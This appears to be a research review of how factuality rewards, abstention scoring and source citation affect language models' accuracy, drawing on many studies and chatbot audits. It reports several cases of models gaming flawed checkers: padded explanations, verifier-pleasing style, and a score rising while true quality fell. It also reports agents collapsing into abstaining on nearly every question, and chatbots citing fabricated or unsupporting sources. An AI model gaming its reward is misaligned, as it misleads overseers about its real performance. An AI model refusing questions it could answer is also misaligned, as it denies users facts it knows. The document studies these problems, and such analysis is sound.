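A model may leave out a fact in one answer and state it correctly in the next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, use this to reward completeness without asking people what a good answer should contain. Their method, KLCF, samples eight answers to each question from the starting model, extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist for that question. During training, the model earns

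recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

where the counts refer to checklist items. A high recall means that one answer contains most of what the starting model could say correctly across several attempts.

To score claims that aren't on the checklist, Li and colleagues trained a small model to estimate from a claim's wording alone whether it is true. They trained it on the claims that Wikipedia had supported or refuted. The full reward combines this truthfulness score with both checklist scores and adds smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

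KLCF does all its searching before reinforcement learning begins. Scoring an answer took 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore with its steps run in parallel. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took 20 hours.

The table shows how Qwen2.5 14B performed under different weights. Recall@32 is recall with the target K set at 32, on a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia. The win rate is against the starting model on a different set.

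| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | FActScore | Recall@32 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 46.8% | 0.661 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.681 | 94.6% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 36.8% |

As in Meta's experiments, the reward that produced the highest factuality score also produced the answers the judge rated lowest. The checklist alone hardly improved FActScore, and the truthfulness score alone made the model say much less. Using both together raised FActScore by 14 points without making the answers less detailed.

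The high win rates are for a starting model that hadn't learned to follow instructions. For a version that had, the win rate was still 97.6%, but FActScore rose only from 61.1% to 65.0%. Precision on the set used for the win rates rose by two points, while recall rose from 0.41 to 0.69. KLCF seems to have helped that model mainly by getting it to say more of what it knew.

KLCF is designed not to teach new facts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it could reinforce the starting model's errors, and they rely on the Wikipedia check to remove them. But claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes are left out of both the checklist and the truthfulness model's training data. The truthfulness model still has to score such claims when they appear in an answer, though it wasn't trained on labelled examples of them.

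### What developers disclose

xAI announced that the later training of Grok 4.1 focused on reducing factual errors in answers to information-seeking questions. The company measured the share of atomic claims that were wrong, using real user questions and FActScore's biographies, with web search switched on. VentureBeat reports error rates of 4.22% on the user questions and 2.97% on the biographies, down from 12.09% and 9.89% for Grok 4 Fast. Some of the improvement could come from better use of search.

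xAI also used reasoning models to score answers during training. In the announcement, which OODA Loop's *Grok 4.1* reproduces, the company connects this with style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, a list that doesn't name factuality. It would be a mistake to assume that xAI used its published error measure as a reward.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that simply adding a penalty for false claims to the reward for good medical answers invites reward hacking. The model's training reward instead weights each claim by how much information it carries, so repeated claims count for less. The size of the penalty also depends on how well the answer performs the medical task.

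### Missing evidence

GRPO compares answers within a group, so when a search misses the evidence for a true claim, what the model learns depends on how the other answers score. Suppose a model writes two answers about a minor composer, each with ten true claims. One keeps to well-known facts, and the search confirms nine. The other includes details from a printed book, and the search confirms only five. Meta's precision term gives them 0.82 and 0.45, so training makes the second answer less likely even though all its claims are true.

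Amatya and colleagues provide direct evidence that rewards contain this error. They checked the same biography claims against web pages and against Wikipedia, and Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims the web supported. The choice of source also affected which methods seemed to work. The model trained with Meta's reward was slightly less precise than the untrained one when judged by web search, but significantly more precise when judged by Wikipedia.

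VeriScore sometimes rejects claims even when the search results support them. In the same study, two people read 300 claims along with the search results. Where they agreed, VeriScore had been right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on it would therefore penalise many true, documented statements.

None of these studies shows what such penalties do to a model over a full training run. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with a checker that uses a narrow source and one with a checker that uses a broad source, and then counting the true but obscure facts in each copy's answers. Until someone does that, the loss of obscure knowledge is a plausible inference from how the reward works.

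### Ambiguous labels

Rewards contain the same kind of disagreement that Seo and colleagues found in verification benchmarks. The two readers in Amatya and colleagues' audit agreed on whether the web evidence supported a claim only 78% of the time, and both thought that 24 of the 300 "claims" weren't claims. The checker was inconsistent too, extracting identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers when it processed them twice.

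We know the effect of this noise on training mainly by analogy. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small model to explain decisions made by access rules, such as whether to let a software agent use a tool. Because a program can calculate exactly which features determined each decision, the researchers could train the model with a flawed checker and still measure how good its explanations were. Random errors in the checker slowed the learning but didn't misdirect it.

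Random errors in a factuality checker should narrow the gap between a better and a worse answer but not reverse it on average. Real ambiguity is a bigger problem, because a checker usually resolves it the same way every time and the model can learn to write whatever the checker accepts. *FARCA* (2026) argues that existing methods generally use a checker's output without assessing its reliability, and it responds by giving less weight to unreliable verdicts. This should help when the checker's output shows low confidence, but probably not when the checker is confidently wrong.

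### Shortcuts that become targets

FEVER's classifiers picked up clues that annotators had left by accident, but a model in training can create such clues itself. The evidence for these shortcuts is direct, since the immigration facts, the very short answers and the drift towards the style a verifier scores highly all came from models trained on factuality rewards.

Arunkumar and colleagues show how misleading the training score can become. One of their checkers tested only whether the features the model cited were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cited every feature always passed. By the end of training, this checker's score was 0.94, but the true quality of the explanations had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. In one late example, the model cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Training on the exact reward raised true quality to 0.87, so the task itself wasn't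 the obstacle.

A better verifier reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weaker verifier, which agreed with a panel of reference models 76–82% of the time, or a stronger one, which agreed 92% of the time. With the weaker verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off, but the two stayed close with the stronger one. Both verifiers graded answers against lists of criteria and didn't check claims against sources, so the exact percentages may not apply to factuality rewards.

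KLCF's truthfulness model judges claims without evidence, as the claim-only classifiers on FEVER did, so it could learn to rely on phrases that tend to appear in false claims. Nobody has reported whether it does. Li and colleagues' gains on tests that use outside evidence show that the model learned more than such shortcuts, but they don't rule out that it learned some.

Developers can look for shortcuts in a checker before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality, some padded, and measured how often each checker ranked the worse of two higher. The checker that rewarded citing everything did so 21% of the time. Developers could test a factuality reward the same way, using pairs of answers in which one is padded, off-topic or needlessly vague.

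### Old facts and live search

A checker that uses live search during training can penalise a statement that was correct at the model's training cutoff. If a company has since appointed a new head, the checker rejects the old name, and the model may learn to leave out names that could change. Including a date in the answer helps only if the extractor keeps the date and the verifier uses it.

Saved evidence stays the same during a training run, but it still goes out of date. Binary RAR uses pages collected in advance, and KLCF uses a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. Li and colleagues describe their checklists as "permanently reusable", which can be true only of checklists about facts that don't change.

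This concern rests on analogy, because none of these reward studies measured the effect of dates. In the closest experiment, Arunkumar and colleagues tested a checker that used an outdated set of rules. With one important rule missing, it gave the wrong decision in 10% of all possible situations. But it ranked the worse of two explanations higher only 4% of the time, because its mistakes often affected both equally. Outdated facts may affect competing answers less equally. For example, if one answer names a company's former head and another gives no name, a checker using today's pages would penalise only the first.

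## When should a model be rewarded for not answering?

A factuality reward also has to score the response "I don't know". The "not enough evidence" labels in fact-checking data are unreliable targets for training a model to abstain, because annotators chose them based on the evidence, not on whether the model could answer correctly. A model may correctly answer where Marie Curie was born even if the page it retrieved doesn't mention it, and may answer incorrectly even if the page does. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. Models answered many questions correctly even when the text was insufficient. When it was sufficient, they usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

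A label for abstention has to come from the model's own record of right and wrong answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied an earlier method called R-Tuning by sampling 256 answers to each training question and changing the target to "I don't know" if none was correct. Such a label applies only to that model at that stage of its training. Sometimes a user needs to know both that the documents lack an answer and what the model believes, as in "These documents don't give her birthplace, but I believe it was Warsaw."

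### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. The researchers argue that such guesses persist because of how developers test models. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, so even a date picked at random scores higher on average than abstaining.

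This holds for any model, including one that searches the web, because a search can fail. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, adds that some questions can't be answered, whatever the model's size or search ability. A model that never makes things up must therefore sometimes abstain.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing invented facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example of how this affects rankings. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three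 quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

### What a wrong answer should cost

The remedy is a penalty for errors. Let a correct answer score 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

which is positive only when p > L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L / (1 + L) = t, which gives

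L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%.

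A reward of t for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive, since answering scores p on average and abstaining scores t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version. GRPO compares rewards within a group and usually divides the differences by the group's spread, so both versions would train a model identically.

### Three-way rewards on short questions

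TruthRL gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being correct is above 50%. Wei and colleagues compared this three-way reward with a two-way reward that gave −1 for both abstentions and errors. If a group of sampled answers contains only errors and abstentions, the two-way reward gives them all the same score, while the three-way reward gives abstentions a higher score. If the group also contains a correct answer, both rewards give that answer the highest score.

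They trained models on questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents.

| Method | CRAG: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average of four tests: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
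| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Across the four tests, the three-way reward lowered correct answers by an average of 7.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 28.9. That is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 27% of the benefit of a right one (7.8 / 28.9). Correct answers fell most on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. They dropped from 26.1% to 15.0%, a loss of about two fifths, while wrong answers dropped from 73.7% to 15.9%.

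Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions it had failed in all 256 samples. This lowered its score on CRAG, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the labels marking these questions became outdated as the model learned.

### Choosing what to keep in a long answer

A choice between answering and abstaining is too coarse for a biography with forty claims. *Only Say What You Know* instead trains a model to base its answer only on the reasoning steps it labels reliable. To create the training data, the model first writes its reasoning and a draft answer. VeriScore then checks each reasoning step against search results, and the step is labeled "reliable" if the share of its claims that are supported reaches a threshold. GPT-5 rewrites the draft to rely only on the reliable steps,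 without adding anything new. The model then learns by imitation to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer by itself. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-5's rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%.

The study calls this calibration-aware generation. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence are true. For smaller models, a second stage of training brings their predictions closer to those of a larger model trained the same way. These are averages over five sets of questions that call for long answers:

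| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, original | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| trained to abstain | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| calibration-aware | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| calibration-aware, second stage | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, original | 62.7 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| trained to abstain | 47.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 |
| calibration-aware | 72.5 | 78.8 | 73.1 |

The measured loss of correct content is small, at 6.4 points of recall for the 8B model before the second stage and 1.1 for the 14B model. The real loss could be larger because recall is capped. An answer that went from 2K supported claims to K would lose half its correct content with no change in its score. The Qwen3 models' final answers became 56–63% shorter, so such losses could have been substantial.

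Much of the improvement came from imitating more accurate answers rather than from the labels. Training on the rewritten answers without the labels still raised F1@K by 2.3 points for Qwen3 14B and 6.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5.6 and 10.3 points for the full method.

The method also partly reintroduces the confusion between evidence and knowledge, because each label depends on what a search finds.

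### Do models abstain too often?

Abstaining is much easier than finding an answer, so a model rewarded for abstaining can learn to do little else. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent, a model that looks things up over several steps, on questions that need several facts. With no reward for abstaining, it got 49.3% right. When they added a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right.

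In theory, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining should discourage only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. But the agent had not been trained to search beforehand, so its early attempts probably failed often, while abstaining earned a small reward every time. Once it abstained on everything, it could not learn that searching would have earned more.

An agent that had first imitated 5,000 successful searches didn't collapse in this way, though a fixed payment was still costly. Zhang and colleagues got better results by making the payment depend on the question:

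payment = 1 − p^γ

Here p is how often an earlier version of the agent answered the question correctly, and γ sets how strongly to encourage attempts. With γ = 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.13 on a question the earlier version got right half the time and 0.37 on one it got right a tenth of the time. The training procedure also lowers this reward if the agent abstains more than expected.

| Payment for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Share of attempted answers that were correct |
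|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| by question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

The question-based reward lowered correct answers by 2.3 percentage points and cut wrong ones from about 44% to 28% of all questions. This was the best of several settings, so the advantage might be smaller on a new dataset. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the reward could make agents decline more questions about minority cultures or in less common languages, because models tend to know less about them.

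Rewarding "I don't know" doesn't always make a model abstain too often. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Wei and colleagues' R-Tuning model abstained 91.3% of the time, but the TruthRL model abstained only 2.7% of the time, and its accuracy was 84.6%, slightly above the original model's 83.0%. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), abstention on unanswerable questions and accuracy on answerable ones both rose during training.

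The size of the penalty is harder to get right than the derivation suggests. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K with a penalty for errors and found a critical level below which the model kept answering, even on most of the problems it had solved too rarely before training to justify an attempt. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved. At 1.25 times, it abstained on 11% of the test problems it had previously solved in at most five of eight tries, and on 1% of the rest.

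The formula gives the best policy for a model that can accurately estimate its chance of answering each question correctly. In training, those chances change as the model improves, and so does its general tendency to abstain. Developers need to measure how often the trained model abstains on questions it could have answered, rather than assume it has learned the threshold they set.

### Who chooses the threshold?

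The right threshold depends on what the answer is for. A wrong guess in a pub quiz costs little, while a wrong drug dose can do serious harm. Wei and colleagues' own tests show how much the choice matters. They varied the reward for abstaining, r, while keeping 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. Answering then pays when 2p − 1 > r, so the three values they tried correspond to three thresholds:

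| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they score models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains for. If the evaluation also gave half a point for each abstention, the model in the last row would be about two points ahead.

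*Only Say What You Know* likewise tunes its threshold to its own metric. The best values were around 0.4 to 0.5. Its decision rule keeps a step if the probability that it is correct is at least

u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

where u₁ is the value of a correct step and u₂ the cost of a wrong one. A threshold of 0.4 therefore treats a wrong step as costing only two thirds of what a correct one is worth. Few patients asking about a drug would accept that.

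Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that one model can answer more or less readily as required. In their 2026 experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

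It helped to have the model answer twice and abstain if it judged the answers inconsistent. Without a stated rule, this check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but cut its wrong answers from about 44% to 14%.

It is less clear whether training can teach a model to follow a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds, and proposes a new method. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) includes a useful control for such claims, a model whose prompts state varying thresholds but whose reward always uses 0.75. If that model did as well as one whose reward used the threshold in the prompt, matching the reward to the prompt would have added nothing.

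Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold. The developer will therefore have to choose a default for most conversations.

### Doubt or just the phrase?

Training might teach a model which questions usually go with "I don't know", much as FEVER's classifiers learned to associate "did not" with false claims. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found this in models that answer questions about what a robot sees. After fine-tuning, words such as "who" and "design" strongly influenced whether the models abstained, and the models gave the same answer to a question in different scenes.

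*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) offers evidence that this isn't inevitable. Training a model on a mathematics problem with one essential sentence missing made it abstain more on other unanswerable problems. Training on the nearly identical problem with that sentence restored left abstention near its original level. The model had therefore learned from the missing information, not the topic or style. However, a missing premise makes a question unanswerable for everyone, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can recognise gaps in its own knowledge.

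*Only Say What You Know* comes closer to testing that. When the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" in the model's reasoning, its answers became longer, and the reverse change made them shorter, so the labels do affect what the model includes. The labels also tracked factual correctness better than the judgments of an untrained model of the same size.

A more general test is to raise the threshold and see which answers the model drops. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks whether the ratio of correct to wrong answers rises with the threshold. If a model has only learned to use cautious phrases more often, it will drop correct and wrong answers in the same proportion, and the ratio won't change.

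### From short questions to long answers and search

TruthRL's gains carried over from CRAG to other question sets and to mathematics, but all of these have short answers. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites less encouraging earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning generalises poorly across domains and that fine-tuning can even weaken it.

The models trained to abstain in *Only Say What You Know* scored very poorly on long answers, partly because of the metric. Their precision fell along with their recall, which suggests that a refusal counted as zero on both. If so, and if the answers they did give were as precise as before, the 8B model must have refused about 46% of requests (1 − 32.5 / 60.2). A refusal can't earn credit under this metric, just as on the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues criticise. Still, a user who asks for a biography and gets a refusal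 receives none of the facts the model knows.

Abstention may transfer more easily from ordinary user requests to short questions than the other way around. Chen and colleagues trained Binary RAR on ordinary user requests, using one reward function for answers of any length. It gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA's short questions when it was allowed to say "I don't know".

The clearest 2026 result on search comes from *EchoSpec*, which trained a Qwen model to search using a method that doesn't penalise wrong answers, then tested it on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%. The scoring rule predicts this drop, because without a penalty the confidence threshold for answering is zero. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a related finding that search agents trained with reinforcement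 learning answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5% of the cases examined.

A developer therefore can't expect a model that has learned to abstain to keep abstaining after search training that rewards only correct answers. Search training needs its own reward for abstaining, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest adding it only after the model has learned to search.

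## Does searching and citing sources make answers accurate?

A model that doesn't know an answer can look it up instead of abstaining, and the leading chatbots now search the web for many questions and link to the pages they used. Searching often helps, but a link doesn't show that the page supports the sentence that cites it, or that the sentence is true, so researchers have to check both separately.

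### From question to citation

To produce a retrieval-grounded answer, a model first turns the user's question into search queries. A search engine returns pages, and software extracts their text and picks the passages that seem most relevant. The software numbers these passages and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them by number. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also describes methods that write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. That order is riskier because a page may resemble a finished sentence without containing the sentence's facts.

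Each step can fail. The table gives examples from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of chatbots by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The search misses the right page | A month after Portugal's May 2025 election, Copilot answered a question about who had won with the 2024 results |
| The page is wrong or out of date | Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006 |
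| The model misreads the page | Gemini wrote that US tariffs covered "fentanyl-related items", but the cited White House page presents the tariffs as punishment for inaction on fentanyl trafficking |
| The citation doesn't support the sentence | ChatGPT cited Wikipedia's article on the Finnish broadcaster Yle for a statement about the Pope |

A verifier that compares each sentence with its cited page could catch the last two errors but would probably miss the first two, because an answer can match a page that is out of date.

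Models sometimes cite pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses are fabricated. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a case in which a model cited an invented address for a system that counts bus passengers from video.

Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* want readers to be able to check every argument against public sources. Few chatbot users seem to check sources. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

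### Citation precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that most later audits use in some form. Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. A citation that supports only part of its sentence still counts toward precision if no single citation supports the whole sentence but all of its citations together do.

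Here is a four-sentence answer that cites four pages, A to D:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | A gives the city and the year | yes | 1 of 1 |
| She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. | B covers only physics, C only chemistry | yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| She moved to Paris in 1891. | A gives the move and the date, D doesn't mention her | yes | 1 of 2 |
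| Her notebooks are still radioactive. | none | no | – |

Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/5, or 80%. Both scores are below 100% even though all four sentences are true, so neither measures accuracy. If page A gave the wrong birth year and the model copied it, both scores would stay the same.

Measuring both recall and precision helps detect engines that inflate one at the expense of the other. An engine that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision, while one that made a single correct citation in a long answer would have perfect precision but almost no recall.

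In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search chatbots: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human annotators found that, on average, 51.5% of the sentences in the answers were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Chatbots whose answers seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suggest that some chatbots copied text from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since the study compared only four chatbots.

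### News answers

In the EBU study, public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four chatbots 30 common news questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. These were most often problems with sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%).

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
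|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the overall rate considerably. The other three chatbots together had significant problems in about 34% of answers. Gemini's sourcing was at least three times as likely as the others' to have a serious fault, but all four chatbots had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

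The test may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing problems. Each question began with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. Ordinary users rarely make such requests. The judges worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, and one participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI over copyright. The judges therefore had a reason to be strict, though many of the published examples are errors that anyone can confirm.

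The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers the BBC evaluated that had a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The improvement is approximate because the two rounds used different questions and some different product versions.

Newer audits are harder to turn into an error rate. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current, and several chatbots applied rules from one part of the United Kingdom to all of it.

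Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which draws on 12,542 answers judged by experts, reports a much worse result, with flaws in 90% of answers about the US midterm elections. It counts partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled outlets as flaws, as well as factual errors, so an answer could count as flawed even if every statement in it was true.

### Long reports with many citations

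Deep research systems run many searches and write long reports with dozens of citations. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions, using a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. They checked the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. The share that supported their claims was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Onweller and colleagues call this measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim, so even a true claim fails if the page doesn't mention it.

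They then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that a model could make:

| Maximum tool calls | Supported, GPT-5.4 | Supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Their explanation is that models mix up facts when they have too much material to combine. The scoring may also have contributed. If a passage has one citation at the end, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, so a longer report with long passages could lose marks for sentences the citation was never meant to cover.

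Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The best system scored 65% for citation quality on another benchmark, drawn from real requests to Perplexity. These tests used different questions and scoring rules, so the differences between their scores are not evidence of progress or decline.

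Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, compared each statement in an answer with every source the system had listed, whether or not the statement cited it. They put 303 questions to nine systems and used a language model as the judge. In GPT-5's deep research mode, 12.5% of relevant statements had no support from any listed source, compared with 58.9% in its ordinary web search.

Some of their other figures look doubtful. Perplexity's deep research tool averaged about six citations per answer, and 58% of its citations were accurate. Yet its sources supported only 2.5% of its relevant statements, or about one supported statement for every six answers. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge labeled irrelevant. The judge's decisions also correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators.

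*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines the intermediate steps of three open-source systems to find out where citations go wrong. In such a system, one model may summarise pages, another may turn the summaries into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, may assemble the report. The researchers compared each model's output only with the input it had received, so they could separate new mistakes from those already in the input.

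Models rarely made mistakes when they summarised one page at a time. In a system called MS-Agent, less than 1% of the sampled sentences in single-page summaries had an error. In Nvidia's AI-Q, which summarised all the results of a search together, the rate was 62%. The two systems use different models, which could explain part of the gap.

The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of its errors were statements that its input didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it original excerpts instead of another model's notes raised citation recall by about five points. A language model judged these errors too, and it matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences.

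Medical answers can also include valid links that don't fully support them. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes an audit of medical statements, SourceCheckup, that found this problem even with models that retrieved documents. The paper also discusses whether a source is adequate for the user's situation. A page about adults may fully support a stated dose, but relying on it for a child could be dangerous.

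### When the search returns nothing

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had language models write 92 news stories containing false claims, including one about a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. They extracted 697 claims from GPT-4o's stories and checked each by hand. GPT-4o then judged the claims, once from memory and once with Google results.

| Verdict | True claims, memory | True claims, search | False claims, memory | False claims, search |
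|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87% | 68% | 39% | 72% |
| Wrong | 2% | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| None given | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

Search made the model much better at judging false claims but worse at judging true ones. The model also gave a verdict more often with search, but only 84% of those verdicts were correct, compared with 91% without it.

Google returned nothing for 114 claims. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and got 64 right. It could have got most of these right by treating an empty search as proof that a claim was false, because about three quarters of all the claims were false. Yao and colleagues suspect that the prompt encouraged this, because it introduced an empty list with the words "Here are the related search snippets". On a collection of mostly true claims, the same approach would wrongly label many of them false.

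If a search finds no reports of a volcanic eruption near Worcester, that is evidence against the eruption, because a real one would have made news around the world. Another of the stories mentions a free rave in a park in Watertown, a small city near Boston. Finding nothing about the rave is much weaker evidence against it, because a real one might leave no trace online.

Chatbots have made this mistake in public as well. In one answer included in the EBU report, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one.

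Searching also seems to have made chatbots less likely to decline to answer. They refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the EBU study. The report quotes NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots failed to answer 31% of its test questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard links the change to live web search. A chatbot that once said its knowledge was out of date can now nearly always find some page to base an answer on, even if the page doesn't settle the question.

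### Conflicting and unreliable pages

A model that follows its sources closely will also follow bad ones. Venkit and colleagues cite ClashEval (2024), in which language models overrode their correct prior knowledge with incorrect retrieved text more than 60% of the time. A model that answers questions therefore has to assess whether a page is credible.

Judges in the EBU study saw little sign that chatbots assessed the credibility of their sources. Yle's journalists complained that chatbots presented social media posts and personal blogs alongside established news organisations without indicating any difference in credibility. Czech Radio found ChatGPT and Copilot citing a site that, it said, Czech military intelligence had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. The headline of a 2026 Euronews article, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet*, indicates that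 the problem persisted.

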